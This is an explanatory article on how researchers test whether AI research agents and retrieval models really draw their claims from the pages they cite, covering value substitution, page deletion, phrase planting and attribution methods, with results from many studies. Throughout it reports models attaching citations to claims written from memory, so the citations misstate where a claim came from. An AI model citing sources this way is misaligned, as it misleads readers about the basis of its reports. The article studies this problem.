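# Testing whether AI research agents use their sources by editing the pages they read

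## What the test asks, and why checking citations does not answer it

A research agent is a language model that plans searches, reads web pages over many steps and writes a report with citations. OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and other companies sell such agents as "deep research" products. A language model can also state many facts from its training alone. Researchers call this store of facts parametric memory, after the parameters, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. An agent can write a sentence from parametric memory and then link it to a page that happens to agree, but a reader who sees the link will usually assume that the sentence came from that page.

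One way to tell the difference is to replace a fact on a page the agent reads, such as a year, with a false one, ask the same question again, and check which year appears in the new report. If the false year appears, the agent almost certainly took it from the page. If the true year still appears, the agent got it from somewhere else, most likely its parametric memory.

### How a research agent writes its report

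*Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, divides a research agent's work into four parts. The agent breaks the question into smaller ones. It searches, opens pages and filters what it finds. It keeps notes, which it updates and prunes (called "memory management" in the survey, though unrelated to the knowledge stored in the model's weights). Finally, it writes the answer, with citations. The agent can repeat this loop many times, unlike standard retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches passages that resemble the question and a model answers from them.

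Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the company's own commercial system. A lead agent makes a plan, saves it, and starts several subagents, which search in parallel and return condensed findings. The lead agent combines these and starts more research if it needs to. Once it has enough, a separate "CitationAgent" goes through the documents and the report to pick where citations belong, so the citations are added to text that another component has already written.

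Parametric memory can enter at almost any of these steps, since a language model performs each one. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares the flow of information through such systems to a game of telephone. It examines three open-source systems in which one agent condenses pages, another writes notes from them and an "orchestrator" assembles the report. In one, MS-Agent, the orchestrator writes its plan before any web search, so any facts in the plan must come from the user's question or the model's memory.

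To find where errors start, Hirsch and colleagues compared sampled sentences with the inputs of the agent that wrote them. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 3.8% of the snippets that an agent took from a single document were faulty, compared with 70.8% of the sentences in the research notes. They traced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, meaning sentences that its inputs did not fully support, and the rest were citation mistakes. The model may have remembered the hallucinated material or made it up. A remembered fact that also appears in the inputs passes the comparison, so these figures do not measure how much of a report comes from memory.

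### Supported and faithful citations

In an invented example, a user asks an agent for a report on the great suspension bridges. The agent opens several pages, including a local history site that gives 1981 as the opening year of the Humber Bridge in northern England. Its report includes the sentence "The Humber Bridge opened in 1981", with a link to the site. The year is right, the link works, and the page supports the sentence.

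The agent may have read the year on the site and copied it into its notes. Or the model may have put "Humber Bridge (1981)" into its outline from memory before the first search, and the agent later opened the site, found nothing to correct and attached the link. The sentence and citation in the report are the same either way. But if the year came from the outline, the report would still have given the year as 1981 even if the site had no date on it.

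A citation is *supported* if its page backs the claim. It is *faithful* if, in addition, the page influenced the claim. The link to the history site is supported whichever way the agent worked, but it is faithful only if the agent got the year from the site. The standard definition comes from Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, a preprint that came out in published form in 2025. On their account a citation that ties a statement to a document is faithful when three things hold:

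- the document is among those that the model retrieved;
- the document supports the statement, which they call correctness;
- the document had a causal impact on the statement.

They call the failure in the bridge case post-rationalisation, meaning that the model has its answer first and then finds a document to fit it. In their example, a model asked for Germany's capital has "Berlin" from memory and searches its documents for that word. It might cite a page about Berlin's night-life, an error that anyone who checks will notice. But it might also cite a page stating that Berlin is the capital, and then its output is identical to that of a model that had read the page and used it.

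Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is abstract and add two conditions that any faithful citation should meet. First, if someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or reach the same statement another way, for instance by relying on other evidence or its memory. Second, if someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citation should too. Their experiment tested the second condition on one model, Cohere's Command R+. They pasted short phrases from the model's earlier answers into other documents, and the model then cited those documents in up to 57% of cases. A later and more tightly controlled reproduction, *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026), found a rate of 10.7% for its baseline model across four datasets, with a range of 2.9% to 14.8%. These results suggest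 that the problem is real but that its size depends heavily on the material.

*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) points out that a passage that agrees with a claim it did not produce cannot confirm that claim, because a model that picks its citations after writing will pick ones that agree. The reader sees a source that agrees and never learns what an open-minded search would have found. This does not matter to someone who only wants to confirm the year a bridge was built, provided the claim is true and the page supports it. But when a fact has changed since the model's training, an agent that relies on memory will keep giving the old figure, and it can usually find an old page to cite for it.

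### What citation audits check

Most audits of deep research reports are concerned with support. Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, put 303 questions to nine public search and research systems. They split each answer into statements and drew up two tables of ones and zeros, with a row for each statement and a column for each source. The citation table C records which sources a statement cites. The support table S records which sources back it, and a language model fills it in after reading the text of the pages. Two of their measures come from laying one table over the other:

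- citation accuracy = sum of (C × S), cell by cell, ÷ sum of C
- citation thoroughness = sum of (C × S), cell by cell, ÷ sum of S

In the worked example, an answer has seven citations, four of which point to a source that supports the statement. There are ten pairs in total in which a source supports a statement, so accuracy is 4/7 and thoroughness is 4/10. Among the commercial products, GPT-5's deep research mode reached an accuracy of 79.1% and Perplexity's reached 58.0%. These figures are somewhat noisy, because the judging model's verdicts on support correlated only moderately (0.62) with those of human annotators.

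In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) audited 14 models with three increasingly difficult checks: whether the link opens, whether the page is on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supports the specific facts. For the eleven commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and over 80% of pages were relevant, but the share of citations that passed the factual check ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. When the limit on tool calls (searches and page fetches) rose from 2 to 150, the share passing the factual check fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a collection of unsolved biomedical questions for agents, includes a similar audit, in which 37.4% of 4,649 citations to works that exist had full support.

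Such audits are useful to anyone who relies on these reports, because a citation that doesn't support its claim is useless however it was produced. But they only compare a finished sentence with a page, and don't check how the model produced the sentence. Our sentence about the Humber Bridge is marked as supported even if the model wrote the year from memory before opening a browser. Abbas and colleagues found that a standard support check does no better than chance at identifying claims made from memory.

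An agent may also have used a page even when its citation fails the check. Onweller and colleagues suspect that models which cite more have to keep track of more passages and mix up facts between them. If they are right, many of the failed citations point to pages that did influence the claim, even though the model confused their facts with those from other pages.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, put the gap in two short questions. Checks on the output can answer "Could this source support the claim?" but are silent on "Did this source cause the claim?"

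### Changing the page

Answering a question about causes requires an intervention, and the condition about altered information in Wallat and colleagues' paper provides one. The experimenter changes one fact in what the agent reads, runs the same question again with the same model and search tools, and compares the two reports. In the bridge case, 1981 is the *original value*. The experimenter might choose 1977 as the *edited value* and write it into the history site and every other page that has the date. Replacing a fact throughout the material and rerunning the question is called *value substitution*. The replacement has to be thorough, because if one page still had 1981, the agent could copy the date from there and seem to have recalled it from memory.

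Anthropic notes that its agents differ between runs even when the prompts are identical, so one might search three sources and another ten. This complicates comparing reports, because a paragraph may disappear after the edit without the edit having caused it. The edited value is much better evidence. Hardly any other source will give 1977 as the year the bridge opened, so if that year appears in the report, it almost certainly came from the edited pages.

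A report that keeps the original value is harder to interpret. Wallat and colleagues allow that a model may reach the same statement by a different route. An agent might have used the history site faithfully in the first run, found the altered date implausible in the second, and fallen back on what it remembered. So a report that still gives 1981 shows only that the agent could do without the page, not that it never used it. Some models make this easier to see by giving both years and saying that the source looks wrong.

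Van Dort and Heuss would also look inside the model. They argue that inputs and outputs alone cannot reveal faithfulness, since a model can produce identical text whether it took a fact from a document or from memory. This is true of a single report. Value substitution partly avoids this problem by producing a second report from a different input. Van Dort and Heuss also varied the input in their own experiment. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then swapped internal signals between the two runs to see which signals controlled the decision to cite.

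In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, whether the model cited a document depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the question and the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. Citing and answering may therefore be separate processes that run in parallel. This evidence comes from one model on one-fact questions, but if the pattern holds more widely, editing a page can show that a claim depends on its source without showing why the model added the citation.

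### An older experiment in question answering

Researchers swapped facts this way before research agents existed. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took questions whose answer was a name, a date, a number or a place and replaced that answer wherever it appeared in the accompanying passage. One question was whom the United States fought in the First World War. The model answered "Germany" when given the original passage, and it gave the same answer after Longpre and colleagues changed the passage to say that the United States declared war on Taiwan.

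They counted only questions that a model had answered correctly before the swap, and summed up the result in a memorization ratio:

M = p(original) ÷ (p(original) + p(substitute))

Here p(original) is the share of answers that repeat the old fact after the swap, and p(substitute) is the share that give the new one. The ratio excludes answers that match neither, of which there were many. A model trained on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, rarely gave the substitute more than half the time and repeated the original in up to 20% of cases. A model trained on questions about news articles did so in up to 75%. The ratio also rose with model size, across models from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

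These numbers are dated, because the models were small by later standards. Longpre and colleagues had also trained them on the same kinds of questions as in the tests, and in some tests on the exact same questions, so "memory" included answers the models had only recently learned. The setting was far simpler than a research agent's. Each model received a single passage and answered in a few words, without citations, so the experimenters always knew what it had read and where to look for the changed fact.

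## The basic test: change one value in the passages and ask again

Abbas and colleagues made this experiment more like the work of a research agent by testing answers with citations. Their models read five passages instead of one and wrote a short answer with numbered references to them. A single test could therefore show both where a fact came from and whether the model had attached a citation to it. The models did not search for anything, so the experimenters still knew exactly what the models had read.

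### The procedure

One of the questions was when Apple made the first iPhone. The test has five steps:

1. Ask the question. The model receives it with the five passages and writes an answer with citations.
2. Pick a value. A program looks for a number that appears in both the answer and the passages, here 2007. It skips any number that also appears in the question, because the model could still copy it from there after the edit.
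3. Replace the value everywhere. The program writes a false value, here 1967, over every 2007 in the passages and their titles.
4. Ask again, with the same model and instructions but the edited passages.
5. Label the new answer. If it gives 1967, the model took the year from the passages. If it gives 2007, the year came from parametric memory. If it gives neither, the case is undecided and the program discards it.

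Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, answered that the first iPhone came out on June 29, 1967, and cited two passages. The answer is wrong, but its citations are faithful because the year came from the edited passages. When asked who plays Snowman in the film *Smokey and the Bandit*, the model named Jerry Reed and dated the film to 1977, with three citations, although the edited passages gave 1952. The year therefore counts as a claim from memory. The test can't show where the model got the actor's name, because nobody had edited it.

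Step 3 must replace the value in every passage. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports that models tended to give the original answer when only some of the passages contained the new one. When every passage contained the new answer, between 2% and 15% memorisation remained.

The tested value also has to appear in the passages, so the procedure's rates cover only facts that the model could have copied from them. Claims that the model must have remembered or made up, such as a year that appears in none of the passages, are an important group that the rates leave out.

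Abbas and colleagues set the models to always choose the most probable next piece of text, so a second run on unedited passages would repeat the first answer. Any change in the answer after an edit is therefore due to the edit. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, which plants phrases in passages to see whether citations move to them, recommends that every study that edits an input also report the results without the edit. Research agents vary from run to run, so an experimenter has to repeat the unedited run to get that baseline.

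Answers that give both values and object to the source are *conflict-flagged*. A *decided case* is one in which the answer follows the edit, keeps the original value or flags the conflict. Two rates then summarise the outcome:

- follow rate = answers that give the edited value without objection ÷ decided cases
- retention rate = answers that still give the original value, without the edited one ÷ decided cases

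The retention rate is the main figure in the study, where it goes by the name "parametric provenance rate".

### Questions, models and rates

The questions came from *ASQA* (2022), a collection of 6,316 ambiguous factual questions with paragraph-length answers. One asks when the United States broke away from England, which could mean the declaration of independence in 1776 or the peace treaty of 1783. Answers like this often contain dates, which the program can edit.

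Abbas and colleagues relied on an existing test of citation quality for their passages and instructions, from *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* by Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023). The test splits Wikipedia into 100-word passages, and a search program picks the ones that best match each question. Gao and colleagues found that ChatGPT's answers to ASQA questions contained 40.4% of the expected facts when it had five passages and 38.3% when it had none. Because ChatGPT did almost as well from memory, a correct answer to one of these questions is weak evidence that the model has read the passages.

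Abbas and colleagues ran 800 questions per condition on five sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Between 542 and 613 of the answers contained a value to edit. The table shows the outcomes as shares of the decided cases. The last two columns are calculated from the study's counts.

| Model | Decided cases | Retention rate | Conflict-flagged | Follow rate |
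|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 498 | 1.2% | 0% | 98.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 417 | 6.5% | 0% | 93.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 456 | 8.3% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 426 | 8.2% | 0.2% | 91.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 420 | 13.3% | 33.3% | 53.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 446 | 15.7% | 1.1% | 83.2% |

Depending on the model, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the tested claims came from memory even though the passages contradicted them. The rate rose with size among the Qwen models, although the confidence intervals of the three largest overlap. Llama-3.1-8B had nearly twice the rate of the Qwen model closest in size, so model family seems to matter at least as much as parameter count.

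A model can only fall back on a fact it knows, and small models know less, so these results do not show that the smallest model is the most careful reader. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, ran a simpler version of the test on 31 models, placing a single false statement, such as a wrong capital city, just before the question. Larger models gave the memorised answer more often, as in the Qwen results. But when asked for the same facts without the false statement, the smaller models could not say who wrote any of the books in one set of questions. Their near-zero rate of memorised answers on that set therefore shows only that they did not know the answers. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) raises the same problem with the memorization ratio of Longpre and colleagues.

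A *closed-book check*, in which the model answers without sources, helps distinguish a model that reads carefully from one that doesn't know the original value. Abbas and colleagues ran one on Qwen2.5-7B. Of the claims whose value the model could produce unaided, 13.2% came from memory after the edit, compared with 2.9% of the rest. The overall rate of 8.2% averages these two groups, so it would change with the mix of questions even if the model treated its sources the same way.

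Rewording the question could also change the share of memorised answers, by up to 95 percentage points in Fouilhé and colleagues' tests. The largest gap was in Qwen3-14B, between a plain question and a sentence beginning "Of course" that the model had to complete. Further training after the main phase lowered the share by an average of 12.7 points in the Qwen3 family but raised it by 20.9 points in one version of Mistral's Ministral. These prompts were far shorter than five passages of Wikipedia, so the differences may be smaller in a realistic setting.

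Abbas and colleagues saw a similar but milder effect. Their instructions normally included two worked examples of a cited answer. Qwen2.5-7B's retention rate was 5.4% with no examples and 12.6% with four. Abbas and colleagues suggest that examples teach the model to cite, which gives it more citable claims to get wrong. That might explain a larger number of remembered claims, but it is less clear why their share would rise. The number of passages made no significant difference. The rate was 9.1% with one passage and 7.7% with ten.

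### Remembered claims had citations too

In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, between 89% and 100% of the remembered claims had a citation, including all 35 from Qwen2.5-7B. For each of these models, the rate for claims taken from the passages was within a few points of the rate for remembered claims, so a reader can't use the presence of a citation to tell the two apart. The two smallest models cited much less because they often didn't follow the required format.

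The edit removed the remembered value from every passage, so none of these citations could support it. When a claim did come from the passages, the four larger models cited a passage containing the value in 85.7% to 99.5% of cases.

Van Dort and Heuss offer a possible explanation. They found that a name shared by the question and the document was a strong cue for the same Llama model to cite the document. Changing 1977 to 1952 leaves "Smokey and the Bandit" in both, so the cue remains even when the model doesn't use the edited year.

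### Titles that gave the original value away

When Abbas and colleagues first ran the test, their program edited the text of each passage but not its title. This was a flaw, because the instructions they had taken from Gao and colleagues print the title with every passage. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might then have 2029 in its text. If a model answered "2016", the program recorded the answer as coming from memory, even though the model could have read the year in the title.

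Abbas and colleagues discovered this when human readers checked 97 of the labels without knowing what the program had decided. The readers disagreed with 18 of them, and 15 of the disagreements had this cause. The researchers then rechecked the answers that the program had attributed to memory and found the original value still visible in a title or in the question in 31% to 95% of cases, depending on the condition. They changed the program to edit titles as well and to drop any case where the value appeared in the question.

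| Model | Questions | Corrected rate | Uncorrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | ASQA | 15.7% | 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ASQA | 8.2% | 18.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ELI5 | 4.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | QAMPARI | 2.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ASQA | 6.5% | 12.4% |

ELI5 contains "how" and "why" questions from Reddit, and QAMPARI contains questions whose answer is a list. The correction roughly halved the rates on ASQA and cut them by more on ELI5 and QAMPARI. Because the correction changed two things at once, the table does not show how much of the drop is due to titles alone.

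The uncorrected rates all lay between 12% and 22%, which Abbas and colleagues at first mistook for a stable finding across datasets. A leak of this kind always raises the retention rate.

### The size of the change

The program normally moved a date by 18 to 40 years. Abbas and colleagues repeated the test with smaller and larger changes on two models.

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
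|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

The 7B model's retention rate more than tripled between the smallest and the largest change, presumably because a distant date is easier to recognise as wrong. The model knew just as much in all three conditions, so a retention rate means little unless the study also reports how much it changed the values.

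Some edits changed values more than intended. The program treated a number as a year only if it lay between 1600 and 2029, and it multiplied all other numbers by some factor. This is probably why the founding date of the Seljuk Empire, a medieval Turkish state, changed from 1037 to 1866. Qwen2.5-7B kept 1037 and cited two of the edited passages, but a historian would also have rejected a date as implausible as 1866.

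Abbas and colleagues accept this point. They write that the test is better described as measuring resistance to contradicting evidence, which indicates where a claim came from only when the false value is believable. By that standard, the study's best estimates are the rates of 4.6% and 8.5% for changes of 2 to 5 years.

### Answers that objected to the source

Asked when the last season of the television series *Jersey Shore* aired, Qwen2.5-14B gave the edited year, 2029, but added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. Abbas and colleagues had planned to discard answers that contained both the original and edited values. They changed their minds when they found that 140 of this model's answers, or 25.7% of all its records including undecided ones, gave both values and objected to the source. Llama-3.1-8B produced five such answers, the 7B Qwen model one, and the three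 smaller models none.

They identified objections by searching for typical phrases, which they had listed after reading the 14B model's answers, so the search may miss objections that other models word differently. A simpler count supports the same conclusion: 58% of the 14B model's undecided answers contained both values, compared with 16% for the 7B model. The 14B model flagged 193 cases in which the date moved by more than a century, but also 43 in which it moved by only 2 to 5 years, so it was not reacting only to impossible dates.

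The retention rate depends heavily on how one counts conflict-flagged answers. Abbas and colleagues count them as coming from the passages, since they state the edited value, which gives the 14B model a rate of 13.3%. Leaving them out raises the rate to 20.0%, and counting them as coming from memory raises it to 46.7%. None of these choices is clearly right, because a conflict-flagged answer draws on both the passage and the model's memory, so it is safer to report these answers separately.

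### Why entailment checkers missed the remembered claims

An entailment checker is a model that estimates whether one text follows from another. Gao and colleagues score citations with one, and this has become the usual way to test whether a page supports a claim. Abbas and colleagues tried several checkers on their labelled claims, reasoning that a claim from memory might have weaker support.

They measured success by AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen claim from memory as more suspicious than a randomly chosen claim from the passages. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Their main checker scored between 0.452 and 0.553 on the six models, and none of these scores differed reliably from guessing. This was true even though they used each claim's highest support score across the five passages, so that a badly chosen citation would not count against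 it. Three other checkers did no better.

Abbas and colleagues attribute this to models picking citations that agree with what they have already written. That describes ordinary use well, but it can't explain the experiment, in which the checkers read the edited passages. None of Qwen2.5-7B's 35 remembered claims cited a passage that contained the claimed value, yet the checker gave these claims a higher average support score than the ones taken from the passages (0.329 against 0.214).

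A likelier explanation is that small entailment models are not very sensitive to numbers. In a test in *EQUATE* (2019), experimenters changed the quantity in one of two matching sentences from news stories so that the sentences contradicted each other, and an early GPT model's accuracy fell from 72% to 51%. If a checker mostly compares words, it will treat a passage about the first iPhone as support for a sentence about the first iPhone even when the years differ.

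Larger models are better at this. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) gave language models a claim and evidence and asked whether the claim was true. When they replaced a number in a true claim with a random one of the same length, the models correctly rejected between 79% and 97% of the altered claims. When the new number was written out in words, the models rejected only 56% to 86%. Some were also too strict. GPT-5, for example, rejected about a quarter of the unaltered true claims.

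A large model would therefore probably have noticed many of the mismatches that the small checkers missed. But the mismatches exist only because of the edit, so in ordinary use even a perfect checker would find nothing wrong.

### Detecting memory without an edit

Editing passages and rerunning questions is slow, so a detector that worked on a finished answer would be useful. Abbas and colleagues compared ten detection methods on the same claims. The best ones use the model's probabilities at the exact point in the answer where the value appears. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The detector computes these probabilities twice, with and without the passages in the prompt. If the model was already confident of the value without the passages, the probabilities change little, and the detector classifies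 the claim as remembered.

This comparison had an average AUROC of 0.79. Averaging over the whole sentence instead of the one value lowered it to about 0.7, and methods that delete passages and measure the effect scored between 0.59 and 0.67. The same signals were useless when Abbas and colleagues measured them only with the passages present, because the model's confidence in an answer is high once that answer is in the prompt, whether or not the model could have given it without the passages.

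The method's weakness is that a model can know a fact and still take it from the page. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the value unaided for 220 of its claims, but it kept the original value in only 29 of these and followed the edited passages in the other 191. Within these 220 claims, the detector's AUROC was 0.651, compared with 0.776 over all the model's claims. Much of the detector's success thus came from separating facts the model knew from facts it didn't know, which rarely come from memory. In the bridge example, an agent that knew the Humber Bridge opened in 1981 but copied the year from the history site would look just as suspicious as one that never opened the site.

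In real use, a detector would also have to find the doubtful value itself. When Abbas and colleagues had their detector score every number in an answer and pick the most suspicious one, its AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.760 to 0.668.

They then asked whether it would pay to warn readers about suspicious claims. Suppose that missing a remembered claim is *c* times as bad as a false alarm, and that a share *p* of the flagged claims really are from memory. The average gain from each flag is

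p × c − (1 − p) = p(1 + c) − 1

which is positive only if p is greater than 1 ÷ (1 + c). If the two errors are equally bad, more than half of the flags must be right. On ASQA the best share that any model reached was 45%, so warnings would have done more harm than good. If a missed claim is five times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 17%. With that ratio, flagging 35% of the 14B model's claims reduced the total cost of errors by 46%.

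The scores were also not accurate enough to replace the experiment for estimating the overall rate. Even after calibration on 150 labelled cases, the estimate was off by about 4 percentage points, which is a large error when the rates range from 1% to 16%.

### Agreement with human readers

After correcting the program, Abbas and colleagues had three graduate students judge 120 answers from Qwen2.5-14B. The students saw the question, the edited passages and the answer, but did not know which value to look at or what label the program had given. They agreed with the program on 76.9% to 81.7% of the answers, and their majority verdict matched the program's label on 82.8%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.658 for the majority verdict. The students agreed with each other slightly less often, on 74.8% to 81.4% of the answers.

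The students' majority judgment differed from the program's on 20 answers. In 18 of these, the program attributed the value to the passages and the students attributed it to memory. In 15 of those 18, the model had followed the passage while objecting to it. If these conflict-flagged answers had been a separate class, perhaps five real disagreements would remain. The check covered only one model, the one that flags conflicts most.

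### Undecided cases and other limits

Between 19% and 24% of the records were undecided, a larger share than came from memory in any of the models. For Qwen2.5-14B, about 125 of some 545 records were undecided. The share of remembered claims would be about 33% if all of these came from memory and about 10% if none did. The true share is probably not at either extreme, but the study's results can't be used to narrow the range.

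Longpre and colleagues read 40 answers from their own experiment that matched neither the original nor the substitute. Nearly half contained something that was not in the passage. Another fifth were versions of one of the two expected answers that the program had failed to match, such as "Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam". Reading a sample of such answers is therefore an easy way to recover some of them and learn what happened in the rest.

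Matching numbers as strings of characters also causes errors. The program once found "1982" inside "1982-83", and it could take "000" out of "4,000" as a value to edit. These errors and the mishandled early dates affected 25 of Qwen2.5-7B's decided cases, and excluding those cases changed its rate only from 8.2% to 8.0%. Each question also had only one randomly chosen false value, so the confidence intervals do not show how much another choice would have changed the results.

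The program only edits numbers, so it can test some kinds of answer much better than others. About 70% of ASQA answers contained a suitable value, but only 16.5% of ELI5 answers and 21.8% of QAMPARI answers did. The corrected rates for ELI5 and QAMPARI are based on four and three remembered claims, respectively, so they provide little evidence about explanations and lists. This version of the test does not cover arguments, causes and judgements, which make up much of a research report.

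The largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters. Abbas and colleagues suspect that bigger models would rely on memory more, but they may instead flag more conflicts, as the 14B model did. The study's detector doesn't work on most commercial models, because their makers don't reveal the necessary probabilities. Value substitution works without those probabilities, because the experimenter only needs to control what the model reads and see what it writes.

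## Other interventions: deleting, planting and rewording

Value substitution only works on a claim that contains a value to swap. An explanation of why the Humber Bridge took so long to build may contain no such value, but the experimenter can still delete the page it cites and see whether the explanation disappears. Experimenters have also copied words from an answer into another page to see whether the citation moves, and reworded pages to check that the answer stays the same. These tests measure different things, and none directly replaces substitution.

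### Deleting a page

The usual measure of a deletion is the *leave-one-out effect*:

effect of a page = P(claim given all pages) − P(claim given all pages but that one)

Here P is the probability that the model writes the claim. With an open model, the experimenter can keep the original answer fixed and compute its probability with and without the page. With most commercial products, the experimenter has to run the question many times in each condition and count the reports that contain the claim.

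The effect of deleting a page measures how much the page adds to the other information the model has. Deletion is useful for finding out whether the report would have been different if the agent had missed the page. It requires no false text, and it works for explanations and arguments as well as numbers.

It fails when pages repeat each other. Suppose that a history site and an encyclopedia both give 1981 as the year the Humber Bridge opened, and that the model writes the year this often:

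| Pages available | Reports that give 1981 |
|---|---|
| Both | 95% |
| History site only | 95% |
| Encyclopedia only | 95% |
| Neither | 30% |

The leave-one-out effect is 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 for the history site and for the encyclopedia, but deleting both pages lowers the share by 65 percentage points, so leave-one-out misses their combined effect. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) describes the same problem with training data. If two copyright owners hold nearly identical works, removing either one barely changes the model, so a payment scheme based on leave-one-out would pay neither owner. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the problem in teams of agents, where a duplicate can do the work of whichever agent the experimenter removes.

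Search results often repeat the same information. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that documents retrieved for a single query tend to overlap. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, trained search agents on three sets of questions that require facts from several passages. In 19% to 46% of the questions, depending on the set, the passages offered more than one route to the answer. The share is probably higher on the open web, where sites copy from each other.

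The model's memory acts as one more copy of the claim. If the model in the example could give the year unaided in 95% of runs, even deleting both pages would have no effect, and the experimenter still wouldn't know whether the model had read the year or remembered it. Abbas and colleagues point out that deleting a passage removes support for every possible value at once, so the model never has to choose between two. Substitution does force that choice, whereas after a deletion all the remaining evidence still supports 1981. Deletion therefore measures what a page contributes, which can differ from where the claim came from. This may be why detectors based on deletion were poor at identifying remembered claims.

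### Sharing credit between overlapping pages

The *Shapley value*, from game theory, divides the credit among overlapping pages. It imagines that the pages arrive one at a time in random order and averages the change each page makes on arrival. In the bridge example, the history site arrives first half the time and raises the share from 30% to 95%. The other half of the time it arrives second and changes nothing. Its value is

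(0.65 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.325

The encyclopedia gets the same value, and the two add up to the full effect of 0.65. *MaxShapley* (2025), which applies this idea to the sources a search system uses for an answer, notes that the exact calculation needs every subset of the sources. That means 32 conditions for five pages and more than a million for twenty. Few experimenters could test that many conditions with a research agent, which has to run several times in each one.

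An earlier method gets by with a sample of subsets. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, set out to find the sentences that led a model to make a statement, as distinct from those that merely support it. ContextCite works as follows:

1. Keep or remove each sentence of the source material at random, with equal chances.
2. Compute the probability that the model would still write its original statement.
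3. Repeat this with other random selections.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the log-odds of the statement from the sentences present. The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero, because usually only a few sentences matter.
5. Take each sentence's weight as its score.

In one example, 32 random selections were enough for a text of 98 sentences. Leave-one-out would have needed a separate calculation for each sentence.

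Because ContextCite removes many sentences at once, it sometimes removes every copy of a fact, so repeated facts can still receive credit. The credit shrinks as the number of copies grows, because each copy matters only when all the others are missing. That happens in half of the selections when there are two copies, and in one out of 16 when there are five. ContextCite also requires the probability of a fixed answer, so it can't be used with most commercial products. When Abbas and colleagues used it to look for remembered claims in Qwen2.5-7B's answers, it did no better than guessing.

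*AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation needed for leave-one-out, for example by using a smaller model to discard unpromising sources first, but this doesn't help with duplicates. If an experimenter only wants to know whether the pages mattered at all, it is easier to find every page that contains the claim and delete them together.

### Deleting what an agent cited

In *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026) tried deletion on an agent that looks for its own evidence. The agent explored a knowledge graph, a network of people, places and other items with text attached to them. They started with 30 questions and dropped the five that the model could answer without any sources. For each remaining question, they ran the agent, changed the graph according to what it had cited, and ran it again.

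| Change to the graph | Correct answers out of 25 |
|---|---|
| None | 19 (76%) |
| Remove the items the agent cited | 9 (36%) |
| Remove as many uncited items at random | 21 (84%) |
| Remove the items it visited but didn't cite | 17 (68%) |
| Keep only the items it cited | 17 (68%) |

The random removal serves as a control. Any deletion leaves the agent with less to work with, so a drop in accuracy alone would not show that the cited items mattered more than others. Random removal did not lower accuracy, which suggests that the fall to 36% came from losing what the cited items contained. About 31% of the answers still changed in some way after the random removal, so a study that counted changed answers without this control would have exaggerated the importance of the citations.

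Nine answers stayed correct without the cited items, but this doesn't prove that those citations were unfaithful. The agent may have used the cited items the first time and found another route to the answer the second time. The questions came from 2WikiMultiHopQA, the dataset in which Meng and colleagues most often found a second route.

Keeping only the cited items tests whether they are sufficient. They were nearly sufficient for the basic agent, but not for two stricter versions. Accuracy fell from 72% to 24% for the version that could cite only items it had visited, and from 80% to 28% for the version that had to submit its evidence before its answer. All three agents visited 10 to 12 items per question and cited about two. Terrenzi and colleagues conclude that the uncited items also shaped the answers.

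Deleting items also removes the links that an agent follows to navigate, which explains part of the loss. When the links stayed in place and only the text of uncited items was hidden, the stricter versions recovered to 64% and 60%. With 25 questions, each answer is worth four percentage points, so a difference between 19 and 17 correct answers means little.

### Planting words from the answer in another page

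Unlike deletion and substitution, which test the claim, planting tests the citation. Wallat and colleagues first had Command R+ answer a question from five documents and mark the words that each citation covered. They then added one of the marked phrases, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a document that the model had not cited for it, usually leaving the original source in place. The model answered again, and they checked whether it now cited the altered document for that phrase. A bare phrase adds no evidence, so a new citation suggests that the model picks its citations by matching words.

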